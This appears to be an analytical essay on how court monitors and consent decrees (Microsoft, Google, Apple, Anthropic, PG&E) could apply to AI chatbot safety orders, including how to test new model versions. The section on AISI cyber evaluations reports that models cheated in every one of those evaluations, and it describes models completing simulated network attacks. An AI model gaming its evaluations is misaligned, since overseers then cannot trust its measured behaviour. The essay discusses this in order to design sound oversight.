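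### Counting faults in documentation

The judgment required Microsoft to make the protocols "available for use by third parties" but did not specify how accurate the documentation had to be. To measure accuracy, the committee's engineers studied the documents and, for a time, tried to build working software from them. They counted each problem they found as a "technical documentation issue".

According to the US Department of Justice, by early 2006 the government thought Microsoft was too slow in turning the committee's work into better documents. Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol terms from November 2007 to November 2009. It was not due to deliver the last of a new set of documents until June 2009, so the two sides extended the terms again, to May 2011. The government consulted the committee on how much work it could finish in that time.

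In 2010 the two sides agreed on a plan to finish on schedule. Microsoft had about 1,140 active faults that April and was supposed to reduce them to 57 a year later. The committee would stop submitting new faults on 1 January 2011. In December 2010 it found far more than anyone expected, and by the end of the month 6,018 faults were active, many times the previous peak. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) shows that the two sides then dropped their March targets. By 15 April Microsoft and the committee had reduced active faults to 492, partly because the committee had begun rewriting some documents itself.

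The number of known faults depends on how hard people look as well as on how many exist, so the documents had probably not become five times worse in 2010. An AI order that set a maximum number of harmful replies found by a monitor would have the same problem, because a more diligent monitor would make the company look worse. Setting the number and type of test conversations in advance avoids this.

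### What the committee achieved

The government concluded that the protocol documents were complete and good enough, and the judgment expired on 12 May 2011. By then people had downloaded documents more than 574,000 times. Forty-nine companies had licensed the related patents, and Microsoft understood that 24 of them were selling products. These figures show that other companies used the documents, but not that the judgment restored competition.

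More than 400 Microsoft employees and contractors worked on the documentation in 2011, including about 223 engineers and program managers. If each worked on it full-time and cost $150,000 a year, the annual cost would have been over $60 million, excluding the committee's fees. The US judgment probably cost less than that, because many of them worked on the documentation only some of the time and Microsoft had similar duties in Europe.

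*Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, calls the committee instrumental in making the Microsoft remedies work. That seems fair for the documentation, although it took more than eight years and the judgment originally allowed five.

### How far documentation resembles model behaviour

Microsoft's documentation of Windows protocols is easier to check than a chatbot because an engineer can compare a sentence with what Windows does, and others can repeat the comparison. Once Microsoft corrects a sentence, it stays correct until Windows changes.

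It is harder to confirm that a chatbot's failures have been fixed. Suppose a tester found a question that made Meta's chatbot flirt with a teenager, and Meta retrained the model. One good answer afterwards would be weak evidence that the problem was fixed. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300 good answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the question now causes a failure less than once in 100 tries. Testing 6,018 questions this way would take about 1.8 million conversations, all of which might have to be repeated for the next version of the model.

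The committee's methods would still be useful. It ranked faults by priority, kept a list that both sides could see, and checked Microsoft's corrections. A monitor could do the same with an AI system's harmful replies, and could also check a random sample of the system's replies to measure how common harmful ones are.

### The Google search committee

Judge Amit Mehta used the Microsoft committee as a model when he ruled on Google's search monopoly. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with rivals and change its distribution contracts. He signed the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December. It took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years.

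The committee in the Google case has five members, whose expertise can include AI and data privacy as well as software. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one member. A majority of those three then chose the other two, so the members chosen by the government and the states could outvote Google's. In the Microsoft case, the company's nominee had an equal say in choosing the third member, and the court would have decided if the two nominees had disagreed.

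The Google committee can study the company's algorithms as well as its source code. It reports every three months for the first three years. Its reports are confidential, except that the government can use them as evidence when enforcing the judgment. Nobody can require a committee member to testify.

The committee also recommends the data security standards that rivals must meet before they receive Google's data, and the government approves them. Google can ask the judge to review any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires.

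### How the judgment treats generative AI

Mehta included generative AI because people use chatbots to look things up, and he did not want Google to extend its search dominance to chatbots. For example, Google may not require a phone maker to install its Gemini chatbot in order to get the Play app store.

The government and Google disagreed about which products to cover, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The government wanted to include any product that used generative AI, which would have covered features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrower categories, which might have left out anything that was not a mobile app. Judge Mehta used the government's wording but limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information.

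This definition should outlast one that named a model, because it would cover a replacement for Gemini that did the same job. The definition is less clear when applied to a coding assistant that also answers general questions. The judgment concerns how Google distributes these products and what data it shares, so the committee has no duty to check whether Gemini's answers are accurate or safe.

### Mehta's caution

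Mehta was uneasy about predicting such a fast-changing market. In his September opinion, he wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte". Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* describes the pace of generative AI as a determining factor in his thinking.

In December the judge wrote that he had "no intention of becoming a 'central planner'" and was wary of refereeing the "minutiae" of the judgment. He still let Google object to the committee's recommendations because both sides wanted this. They assured him that they would bring him only the most important disputes, but he was sceptical.

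He also rejected the government's proposed ban on "any exclusive contract" for distributing Google's search and AI products, because it was too vague for Rule 65(d). In September he had rejected a ban on circumventing the judgment for the same reason, according to *Antitrust* (Picker, 2025), a casebook that reprints part of the opinion. Yet under the final judgment, the committee must tell the government if it has reason to believe that Google is trying to circumvent the judgment's "intended purposes".

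These decisions are consistent because a monitor's report carries no penalty. A monitor's job can therefore be broader and vaguer than the company's duties. An order against an AI company could limit sexualised conversations to a stated rate and also require the monitor to report any other serious danger to children. The company would not be in contempt over those other dangers, but the state would know about them and could ask the court to add a term to the order.

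### The committee's first year

Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026: Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau (MLex, *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies*, 2026). The other two are Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*).

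Much of the year went on arguments about how the committee should work:

- **Pay.** In February the government and the states wanted members to work full-time and earn about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives. Google, which pays the bill, disagreed, PYMNTS reported.
- **Rivals' secrets.** The committee relies partly on confidential information from other companies. In May the two sides disagreed over how much of it Google could see, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Google needs to know the basis of a recommendation to challenge it, but rivals may not complain if Google will read what they write.
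- **Testimony.** The judgment protects committee members from having to testify but does not mention their staff. The two sides were still negotiating over this in August.
- **Later jobs.** Members cannot work for a competitor for a year after they leave. A US Department of Justice filing in August listed companies that count as competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

The restriction on later jobs would be a particular problem for an AI safety monitor. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for one of these companies or might want to. A short ban makes it easier to recruit them, but a monitor who hopes to join a company soon may be reluctant to criticise it.

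In June Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that he could resolve future disputes "very quickly", according to May (2026), *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In late October Google again told the court that the government's proposed measures went beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

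Both sides have appealed. In July the government and the states asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. It is too early to say whether the committee works, but the judge plainly still faces disputes over details.

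Other judges are still using monitors. In September 2026, a federal court in Virginia ordered Google to change how its advertising technology works with rivals' products. The judgment also requires a monitor, according to *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* (Hale, 2026).

### The Apple e-books monitor

A company can also fight its monitor from the start. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review Apple's antitrust policies and training for two years.

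Apple objected to the monitor's fees, his interview requests and when he started work. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and his first bill was about $138,000 for two weeks. He asked early on to meet senior people, including the designer Jony Ive and the board member Al Gore, who had little to do with e-book prices. Apple also argued that he had started too soon, because Cote had told him to assess its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment.

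Cote refused to suspend the monitorship, and so did a federal appeals court in February 2014. But the appeals court accepted the government's narrower description of the monitor's job. Bromwich could ask for documents and interviews relevant to Apple's compliance programme, but could not investigate whether its executives were breaking antitrust law.

Apple later failed to have the monitor removed. In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship on schedule because Apple had improved its programme, though the department complained that Apple had never cooperated properly.

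The judge could have avoided some of these problems by setting the hourly rates and a budget before Bromwich started, and by listing the people he could interview in the first 90 days. A court order on AI safety should also specify whether the monitor reviews the company's process or its results, since a mandate like Bromwich's might not cover testing a chatbot.

### Epic v. Apple

Apple's next big dispute over a court order shows that a judge can uncover evasion without a standing monitor. In 2021, in a suit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers link to other ways to pay.

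When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of a click, compared with its usual 30%. On a $10 purchase, a developer whose payment company charged 3.5% would pay $3.00 in fees inside the app and $3.05 through the link, so it would have no financial reason to offer the link. Apple also restricted how the links could look and showed customers a warning screen.

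The order did not mention commissions, so Apple could argue that it had followed the text. Epic asked the court to hold Apple in contempt. Gonzalez Rogers heard witnesses and made Apple hand over internal documents about its decision. The documents showed that Apple had considered ways to comply and, as she put it in April 2025, repeatedly "chose the most anticompetitive option". They also contradicted a finance executive's testimony that Apple did not settle on its fee until January 2024. She found that he had lied under oath, held Apple in contempt, and referred the case to federal prosecutors. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said a complete ban on commissions went too far.

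This worked partly because Epic had the money and motivation to pursue the case, and because Apple had announced its new fee publicly. A teenager who receives a harmful reply from a chatbot lacks Epic's legal resources and has no way to know how often other users receive similar replies. Even for Epic, proving the violation took about 15 months.

The finding also depended heavily on Apple's written records. An AI order should therefore require the company to keep records of its test results and its reasons for each release, even if the order also provides for a monitor. The Google judgment imposes a similar duty to keep documents.

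### Designing a monitor's mandate

The three monitorships made different choices:

| Choice | Microsoft | Google search | Apple e-books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses? | One member each, and those two choose a third | Three members, and a majority of them chooses two more | The judge |
| Who pays? | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
| What can the monitor see? | Documents and source code | Documents, source code and algorithms | Material relevant to the compliance programme |
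| Are reports public? | No | No, but the government updates the court | Yes, with redactions |
| Can the government use them to enforce the order? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the monitor set standards? | No, but it decided what to record as a fault | It recommends some, and the government approves them | No, but he could recommend changes |

The company should pay for the committee, because it broke the law and the public should not have to cover the cost, but it should not control the budget. Google has to put any disputed fees into a separate account until the judge decides, and it has to prove that the fees are unreasonable. This stops Google from cutting off the committee's funding, although the judge should still cap the total.

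For an AI safety order, the rule on evidence in the Google judgment is much better than the one in the Microsoft judgment. If a monitor found eight failures in a test that allowed five, keeping that result from the judge would make little sense. The company should first get the transcripts and a chance to dispute them. The public should get the number of failures and a description of the test, but not the secret test questions or the users' conversations.

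The judge should set the limit, because that limit determines whether the company is in contempt. In New Mexico, Biedscheid rejected a monitor who would have chosen both what to measure and how much to allow. The monitor can still write the test conversations within rules stated in the order. If the limit proves too loose or too strict, the monitor should be able to recommend a new one, but the new limit should bind the company only after both sides have had a chance to object and the judge has approved it.

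## When the model changes after the order

The New Mexico decree lasts five years, and Meta will probably replace the models behind its chatbots several times in that time. A replacement can undermine the order in three ways. The new model may fall outside the order's wording. The order may cover the model but rely on a test that no longer measures the danger. Or the test may still work, but a duty the order imposes, such as running a particular filter, may have become pointless.

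### Does the order cover the new version?

In the leading American case on redesigned products, a jury found in 2006 that EchoStar's satellite receivers infringed a TiVo patent on digital video recording. The judge barred EchoStar from further infringement and ordered it to disable the recording function in eight named receiver models within 30 days, according to Midpage's *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corp*. EchoStar rewrote its software and kept the recorders running. The old software looked for codes marking where parts of the video begin. Adamo (2011) explains that EchoStar replaced this "start code detection" with "statistical estimation". TiVo went back to court in 2008, and the trial judge held EchoStar in contempt of both parts of the order.

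In April 2011 all the active judges of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used the dispute to set a new test:

1. The judge looks only at the parts of the product that the earlier trial found to infringe.
2. If the company has changed those parts, the judge decides whether the change is significant. The law firm Finnegan notes that this depends on the kind of product and on earlier technology, and that experts can testify about it.
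3. If the change is significant, the new product is "more than colorably different" from the old one, meaning that the difference is real and not just for show. Contempt is then unavailable even if the new product infringes, and the patent owner has to bring a new case.
4. If the change is not significant, the patent owner must still show that the new product infringes. It has to prove both points by clear and convincing evidence.

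The court threw out the contempt finding on infringement and told the trial judge to apply the new test. It upheld the contempt finding on the eight named models, along with the sanctions, as Banner Witcoff's *Federal Circuit Issues Ruling in TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011) reports. Those receivers were supposed to stop recording, and they still recorded, so it made no difference how the new software worked. EchoStar argued that this part of the order was ambiguous, but seven of the 12 judges held that it had raised the point too late because it had never appealed on that ground, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Changes Law for Post-Injunction Contempt Proceedings*. Less than two weeks later the companies settled for $500 million, so no court ruled on whether statistical estimation was different enough.

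The *TiVo* test would be awkward for a retrained model. Suppose a court found that one of Meta's chatbots made sexual advances to teenagers in one conversation in 500, and banned that chatbot and anything not more than colorably different from it. These are my guesses about how a judge would treat four later versions:

| What Meta changes | Failure rate afterwards | More than colorably different? |
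| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot's name and picture | 1 in 500 | No |
| The weights, with a little extra training | 1 in 500 | Probably not, although every weight may have changed |
| The deployed system, by adding a good filter | 1 in 50,000 | Probably |
| The whole model, trained again from nothing | 1 in 500 | Unclear |

The last row is the difficult one because a finding that a chatbot harms teenagers doesn't list the elements a judge should compare, as a patent does. If the relevant element is the chatbot's behaviour, nothing has changed, but if it is the network that produced the behaviour, that element has changed and the State would need a new trial over an equally harmful chatbot.

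A drafter can avoid having to compare each version of a model with its predecessor by defining the system by what it does and who uses it. If the order covers every chatbot that Meta offers to under-18s in New Mexico, each version has to pass the test. Judge Mehta defined generative AI products by their function in the Google case for much the same reason. Courts applying the German core doctrine also look past superficial changes, but they consider outputs rather than products.

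### An order that already covers future models

Since January 2025, Anthropic has been under a court order that expressly covers future models. Eight music publishers, including Concord and several Universal companies, sued it in October 2023 because Claude reproduced their song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction a month later, but the case had to move from Tennessee to California because the first court had no jurisdiction over Anthropic. The two sides settled part of the request more than 13 months after it was made. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models by then, so an order limited to the 2023 models would have been nearly useless.

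Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January. It requires Anthropic to keep its existing "Guardrails", the measures it uses to prevent infringing outputs. Anthropic must also apply guardrails to new models and products "in a manner consistent with" the existing ones. It can change its guardrails as long as this does not "materially diminish" their efficacy.

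This structure makes sense for a fast-changing product because Anthropic can replace a filter with a better one without asking the judge. But the order includes no description of the guardrails, no record of how well they worked in January 2025 and no method for measuring their efficacy. New Mexico's rule against diminishing Meta's protections has a similar gap.

It is also unclear what Anthropic has to keep constant. Suppose 1,000 users ask for lyrics. The old model generates them for 100 users, and the filter stops 95. A new model has memorised more songs and generates lyrics for 400 users, and the same filter stops 380. The filter still stops 95%, but 20 users now get lyrics instead of five. Anthropic could say it had applied consistent guardrails, and the publishers could say the guardrails no longer worked. A limit on the share of requests in which users get lyrics would have settled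 this.

The order handles procedure better. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing at any time during the case. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, with the publishers' cooperation. It must then either explain in detail when and how it will address the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in on an expedited basis. A written refusal helps the judge see what the sides disagree about. However, the order sets no deadline for Anthropic's answer, and it relies on the publishers to find the failures.

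Apparently no dispute under this procedure had reached Judge Lee by early December 2026, although the parties may have settled some privately. The rest of the case has continued. In March 2025 she declined to stop Anthropic from training future models on the publishers' lyrics, a question the agreement had left open. In October she let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she found it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics without permission and had profited from it.

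### Does the test still measure the risk?

Even if an order covers every future model, the test it relies on can become outdated. This has happened to the simulated company networks that the UK's AISI uses to measure how well AI models can hack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. AISI warned that tests on undefended networks would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack.

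AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
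| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The results overstate what the public versions can do, because the models had their cyber safeguards switched off and a set-up error gave them some extra access at the start. But the results still show how quickly a test can become obsolete.

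Suppose a judge had ordered a company in April to add strict safeguards to any model that finished The Last Ones in at least half its attempts. Mythos Preview would have fallen below the limit. By December, the rule would probably have covered every leading model, without showing which of them could also break into a well-defended network. Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but a pass mark on it would not separate those two from each other. Their times and costs differ, so an order that recorded the cost of a successful attack would stay informative longer than one that recorded only success or failure.

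Courts move much more slowly than this. Judge Biedscheid signed the New Mexico decree 32 months after the State sued. AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete without help. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 32 months, the length would grow 16-fold at the slower rate and more than 100-fold at the faster one. These figures are rough, because AISI used a narrow set of tasks and the trend began only in late 2024, but newer models have since beaten the projection.

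A test of whether a chatbot flirts with teenagers should stay useful longer than a test of hacking ability, because hacking ability tends to rise with each generation of models and flirting does not have to. But a change to the product can still make the test incomplete. If Meta added a voice to its chatbots, 3,000 typed conversations would not capture the voice's tone, and a sentence that looks friendly in a transcript can sound romantic when whispered.

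Test conditions also need updating. AISI has found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured ability. If an order fixed that limit at 2026 levels, tests in 2028 could underestimate what the same model can do, because users could by then afford to run it for much longer. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so testers need to check how a model reached its result as well as record the score.

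### Does the duty still make sense?

A party that thinks an order has become outdated can ask the court to change it. Federal Rule 60(b)(5) lets a judge relieve a party from a judgment if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". Many states have a similar rule.

The Supreme Court set the standard for changing consent decrees in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A court had found Boston's old jail unconstitutional, and in 1979 officials agreed to build a new one with a single person in each cell. The number of prisoners grew, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The lower courts refused, partly because they thought only a "grievous wrong" could justify a change. The Supreme Court replaced that standard with a more flexible one. The party that wants the change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that its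 proposal is suitably tailored to the change. A change in the facts can be enough if it makes compliance much more burdensome, makes the decree unworkable, or makes enforcement harmful to the public.

*Rufo* poses a serious problem for AI companies because a party ordinarily cannot get a decree modified based on events that it actually anticipated when it agreed to the decree. Suppose Meta agreed to run a named filter on every chatbot reply, and two years later released a model that didn't need one. The filter now does little except mistakenly block one in 20 health questions. If Meta asked the court to remove the filter requirement, the State could respond that Meta knew it would replace the model. Meta's best answer would be that it expected a new model but not one that made the filter useless.

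*Horne v. Flores* (2009) would help Meta more. In 2000 a federal court found that Arizona was spending too little on teaching English to pupils still learning it, and later orders required the state to fix the funding. Arizona changed its teaching methods and school management, then asked for relief from the orders. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the lower courts had focused too much on money and should have asked whether the state was now meeting its legal duty by other means. On the same reasoning, a judge should ask whether teenagers are still protected without the filter. The case is an imperfect guide because the Court was also worried about federal judges running state governments for decades, a concern a company cannot raise.

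A plaintiff can also ask for stronger terms. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a judge should consider tougher measures against United Shoe Machinery, a maker of shoe-factory equipment, if an earlier antitrust decree had failed to restore competition. The decree included a review after ten years. That is far too long to wait with a chatbot, but including a review was a good idea because neither side had to prove that something unexpected had happened to get the judge to reexamine the order.

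### An update clause

The New Mexico decree already deals with updates in two places. Before Meta changes how it reports suspected child abuse in the state, the First Judicial District Court requires it to consult the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and test that the change works as intended. Meta must also use its "then most-advanced matching tools" to stop adults it has banned for exploiting children from opening new accounts, so that duty rises as its tools improve. The chatbot clause has nothing similar. These terms could follow the rewritten version:

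1. **Coverage.** The order applies to every chatbot that Meta offers to New Mexico accounts known or estimated to belong to under-18s, whichever model runs it.
2. **Material change.** A change is material if Meta replaces the model or trains it further, removes or replaces a safeguard, or adds characters, memory or a new way to converse, such as voice. Any other change is material if the chatbot fails more than five of 300 new conversations designed to provoke a failure.
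3. **Retesting.** Meta may release a material change only after the chatbot passes the 3,000-conversation release test. The testers must report within ten working days.
4. **No weakening.** Meta may remove or replace a safeguard only if the new version passes that test and does not do clearly worse than the first version that passed it.
5. **Urgent fixes.** Meta may release a change at once if its only purpose is to correct a known failure and it passes the 300-conversation check. Meta must tell the testers within 24 hours and submit the change for the full test. If it fails, Meta must withdraw it or turn the chatbot off for those accounts.
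6. **Review of the test.** Every six months the testers report whether the test still reflects how teenagers use the chatbot and still separates better versions from worse ones. Either side may propose a new test. The old one applies until the judge approves a replacement.
7. **Expiry.** The order ends after five years, or earlier if the chatbot passes the test in use six times in a row. The State may ask for more time if it shows that the danger continues.

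The second term has to be broad enough to cover risky changes, but not so broad that every edited sentence goes to the testers. The 300-conversation check is only a rough screen. If a change raised the failure rate on these hard conversations to 5%, the check would detect the problem almost every time, but at 2% it would do so only a little over half the time. The test in use, run every four months, is partly meant to find what the check misses. Testers would need new conversations each time, because Meta's logs would contain the old ones.

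Small changes can also add up. If Meta edited the chatbot's instructions ten times and each edit raised the failure rate by 10%, the rate would end up 2.6 times as high, though no single edit would look serious. The fourth term therefore compares a new version with the first version that passed rather than with the previous one.

The order could define "clearly worse" by the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If the first version failed two of its 3,000 conversations, the new version would be clearly worse if it failed at least nine. If the first version failed ten, the threshold would be 20, which is the most the release test allows. I would apply this rule only when Meta removes or replaces a safeguard. A general ban on doing worse would punish Meta for an unusually good first result and give it a reason to start with a mediocre one.

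### When waiting does more harm

Ten working days of testing is a modest delay for a new model, and teenagers can meanwhile keep using the old version, which has already passed. In November, AISI needed only four days to run its pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, although it had spent months building the network.

The same delay could be much worse for a safety fix. Suppose a fault raises the chatbot's failure rate to one in 500. If New Mexico's teenagers have about 19,500 conversations a day, as assumed earlier, that means about 39 failures a day, or about 550 over the two weeks of testing. Now suppose Meta has a fix that will probably work but has a one in 20 chance of doubling the failure rate until the testers notice. That risk would add about 27 failures on average, but releasing the fix at once would probably prevent most of the 550, so Meta should release it.

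Turning the chatbot off for those accounts until the fix passes would be safer still. A judge might reasonably prefer that for a chatbot that teenagers use mainly for entertainment. The choice would be harder for a general assistant that some people rely on when they are ill or in distress, because they would lose the good answers as well as the bad ones.

Meta may call every change urgent so that it can use the urgent route. It could present a new model as a safety fix because it fails slightly less often, and release it before anyone had tested its other behaviour. The order should therefore exclude new models and new features from the urgent route, and let the judge suspend the route if Meta misuses it. Meta would then have to repair the old model while it waited for approval of the new one, which would take some engineering time.

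## The expertise courts have and can borrow

Under the update clause for Meta's chatbots, a judge would have to approve new tests and decide whether a fix was really urgent and whether the danger had passed. Most judges have no training in machine learning. They can consult experts, but some scholars have argued that courts are badly suited to this work however good their advisers are.

### Fuller's spider web

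Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, made the classic version of the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People affected by a court's decision take part in it by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and the judge owes them a decision that reason can defend.
2. For that to work, there has to be a clear issue to argue about.
3. In some problems every part affects every other part, so each choice changes the remaining choices and even changes who is affected. Fuller called these problems "polycentric".
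4. Nobody can present evidence on all the possible knock-on effects, so taking part loses its meaning. Such problems should go to a manager who can give directions, or to the people involved, who can strike a deal.

One of Fuller's examples is a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so the museums can't sensibly argue about one painting at a time. He compared such problems to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

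A chatbot is somewhat like this. A stricter filter on romantic conversation also blocks more health questions, and it may send teenagers to a competitor with no filter. The rewritten clause limits over-blocking but does not address the possible move to competitors.

Fuller conceded that almost every lawsuit is polycentric to some degree. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent because it had no underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. If that crossing is like all the others, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents could kill more people than the underpasses save. Courts decide such cases anyway, so we can't tell from the theory whether a chatbot case would be too polycentric for a court to decide.

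### Horowitz's five limits

Horowitz, in *Courts and Social Policy*, looked at what happened after courts tried to solve social problems. The political scientist Howard (1978), in *Review of "The Courts and Social Policy," by Donald L. Horowitz*, lists the five limits Horowitz saw in the way courts work. The examples here are mine:

| Limit | What it could mean in a chatbot case |
| --- | --- |
| Courts focus on rights and remedies | The judge asks whether Meta broke the law before asking what would protect teenagers |
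| They work piecemeal | The order covers one company and one kind of harm |
| They wait for a lawsuit, and then have to respond | The chatbot in the complaint is obsolete by the time of the trial |
| They are poor at finding out how people generally behave | Two hired experts disagree about whether warnings change what teenagers do |
| They have no routine for reviewing a policy | Nobody checks whether the order worked unless one side complains |

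In one of Horowitz's four case studies of these limits, a federal court set out to end racial discrimination in the public schools of Washington, DC. It first sought to equalize resources of every kind, but ended up requiring equal spending per pupil on teachers' salaries, although it had no good evidence that this spending improved learning. School officials complied largely by moving teachers of special subjects from one school to another. A company could similarly comply with a badly chosen chatbot test without making its chatbot safer.

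Howard admired the book but thought Horowitz had picked failures and never asked whether legislatures or agencies would have done better. Research has found similar gaps between intentions and results in organisations of all kinds. *Thinking about Courts* also objects to theories built on a few "worst" cases. It adds that courts rarely try the cases brought to them, and that their most important function may be to give the parties a framework for bargaining.

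### Courts that start a negotiation

Bargaining is central to the best-known defence of courts, *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976). The paper described a change in the federal courts. In a traditional lawsuit, two parties argue about a past event, one pays the other, and the judge's involvement ends. By the 1970s, judges were also hearing cases about school segregation, prisons and job discrimination, in which the main result was a decree that governed the defendant's conduct for years.

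Chayes thought judges seldom wrote these decrees alone. Typically the judge asked both sides to agree on a draft or asked one side to write it. Sometimes that was the defendant, because nobody else had both the technical background and detailed knowledge of the institution. Each side had reason to compromise, since the judge might choose something it liked even less.

Negotiation between the parties partly answers Fuller, who had named agreement as one of two ways to solve a polycentric problem. If the parties negotiate the terms, the judge doesn't have to work out how every part of the problem affects the others. But the terms may still affect people who took no part in the negotiations. Chayes accepted that the weak and unorganised would often be absent, though he thought they were unlikely to do better anywhere else.

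Chayes also listed some advantages of courts. Judges are fairly well protected from political pressure and cannot ignore a valid complaint, and each side has a strong incentive to find information that hurts the other. He admitted that the list was one-sided and that the record of intrusive decrees against officials who resisted them was "not particularly encouraging".

Sabel and Simon (2004), in *Destabilization Rights*, argued that courts had since found a better method. Early decrees often told an institution exactly what to do, while later ones tended to set goals, leave the institution to choose the means, measure the results openly, and let the parties revise the rules as they learned. To get everyone to negotiate, the judge could threaten an outcome that nobody wanted. For instance, the Texas Supreme Court approved an order that would stop state funding of schools unless the state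 came up with a constitutional way to finance them.

Sabel and Simon knew that people can game a measure. Some teachers preparing pupils for an early Texas school test taught them that area is "about multiplication" and perimeter is "about addition", and the pupils passed without much understanding. Their answer was to revise the test, which is also the purpose of the six-monthly review in the update clause.

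Sabel and Simon's theory fits AI companies less well than schools. They wrote about public institutions, whose managers often sympathised with the people suing them and welcomed the money that a decree could bring. Meta would have little reason to welcome an order that limited its chatbots. Rules that keep changing are also harder to enforce through contempt, because a company has to know what the rule was on the day it broke it. A judge can solve this by approving each revision in writing, but then has to understand the revisions. Sabel and Simon described their claims as inconclusive.

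### Judge Alsup and PG&E

The criminal probation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, is a good test of these arguments. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016. A company can't go to prison, so the judge imposed the largest possible fine, an independent monitor and five years of probation, which began in January 2017. William Alsup took over the case when the first judge retired.

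PG&E's power lines then started a series of wildfires. Its fires in October 2017 killed 22 people, and the Camp Fire of November 2018 killed 85 and destroyed the town of Paradise. Trees falling on the lines were a recurring cause, because PG&E had neglected for years to clear the trees around them.

Alsup announced what he wanted to do about it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Show Cause* (2019), dated 9 January:

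- **Tree clearance.** By 21 June, PG&E would inspect its whole grid again and remove or trim every tree that could fall on a line in high wind, even if state law allowed the tree to stay.
- **Inspections.** Engineers would rate the safety of each segment in different winds and certify the ratings under oath. The monitor would spot-check them.
- **Power shutoffs.** PG&E would turn off any line it had not rated as safe for the wind at the time, without considering the inconvenience to customers or its own profits.

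Alsup aimed to reduce the number of wildfires PG&E caused in the 2019 season "to zero". He invited the state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and its fire agency, Cal Fire, to comment within 16 days. He offered to consider adapting his terms if the regulator or the legislature had a better plan.

PG&E's *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019) made an argument much like Fuller's. It said that turning off the power would affect hospitals, water supplies and traffic lights, and that turning off the largest lines could black out parts of the western United States and Canada. PG&E estimated that the tree work would involve clearing 100 million trees, require more than 650,000 full-time workers and cost between $75 billion and $150 billion. The clearing would also cause erosion and flooding, and would take crews away from the places where fires were most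 likely. PG&E said these were policy choices for regulators, who had the expertise and were accountable to the public, and that briefs written in two weeks could not replace the regulators' procedures.

PG&E had a strong incentive to make the job look impossible, but even the lower cost estimate works out at only about $750 a tree, which does not seem absurd for dangerous work beside a power line. Alsup's order contained no cost estimate, and he had asked for an enormous amount of work without knowing its scale.

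### What Alsup adopted

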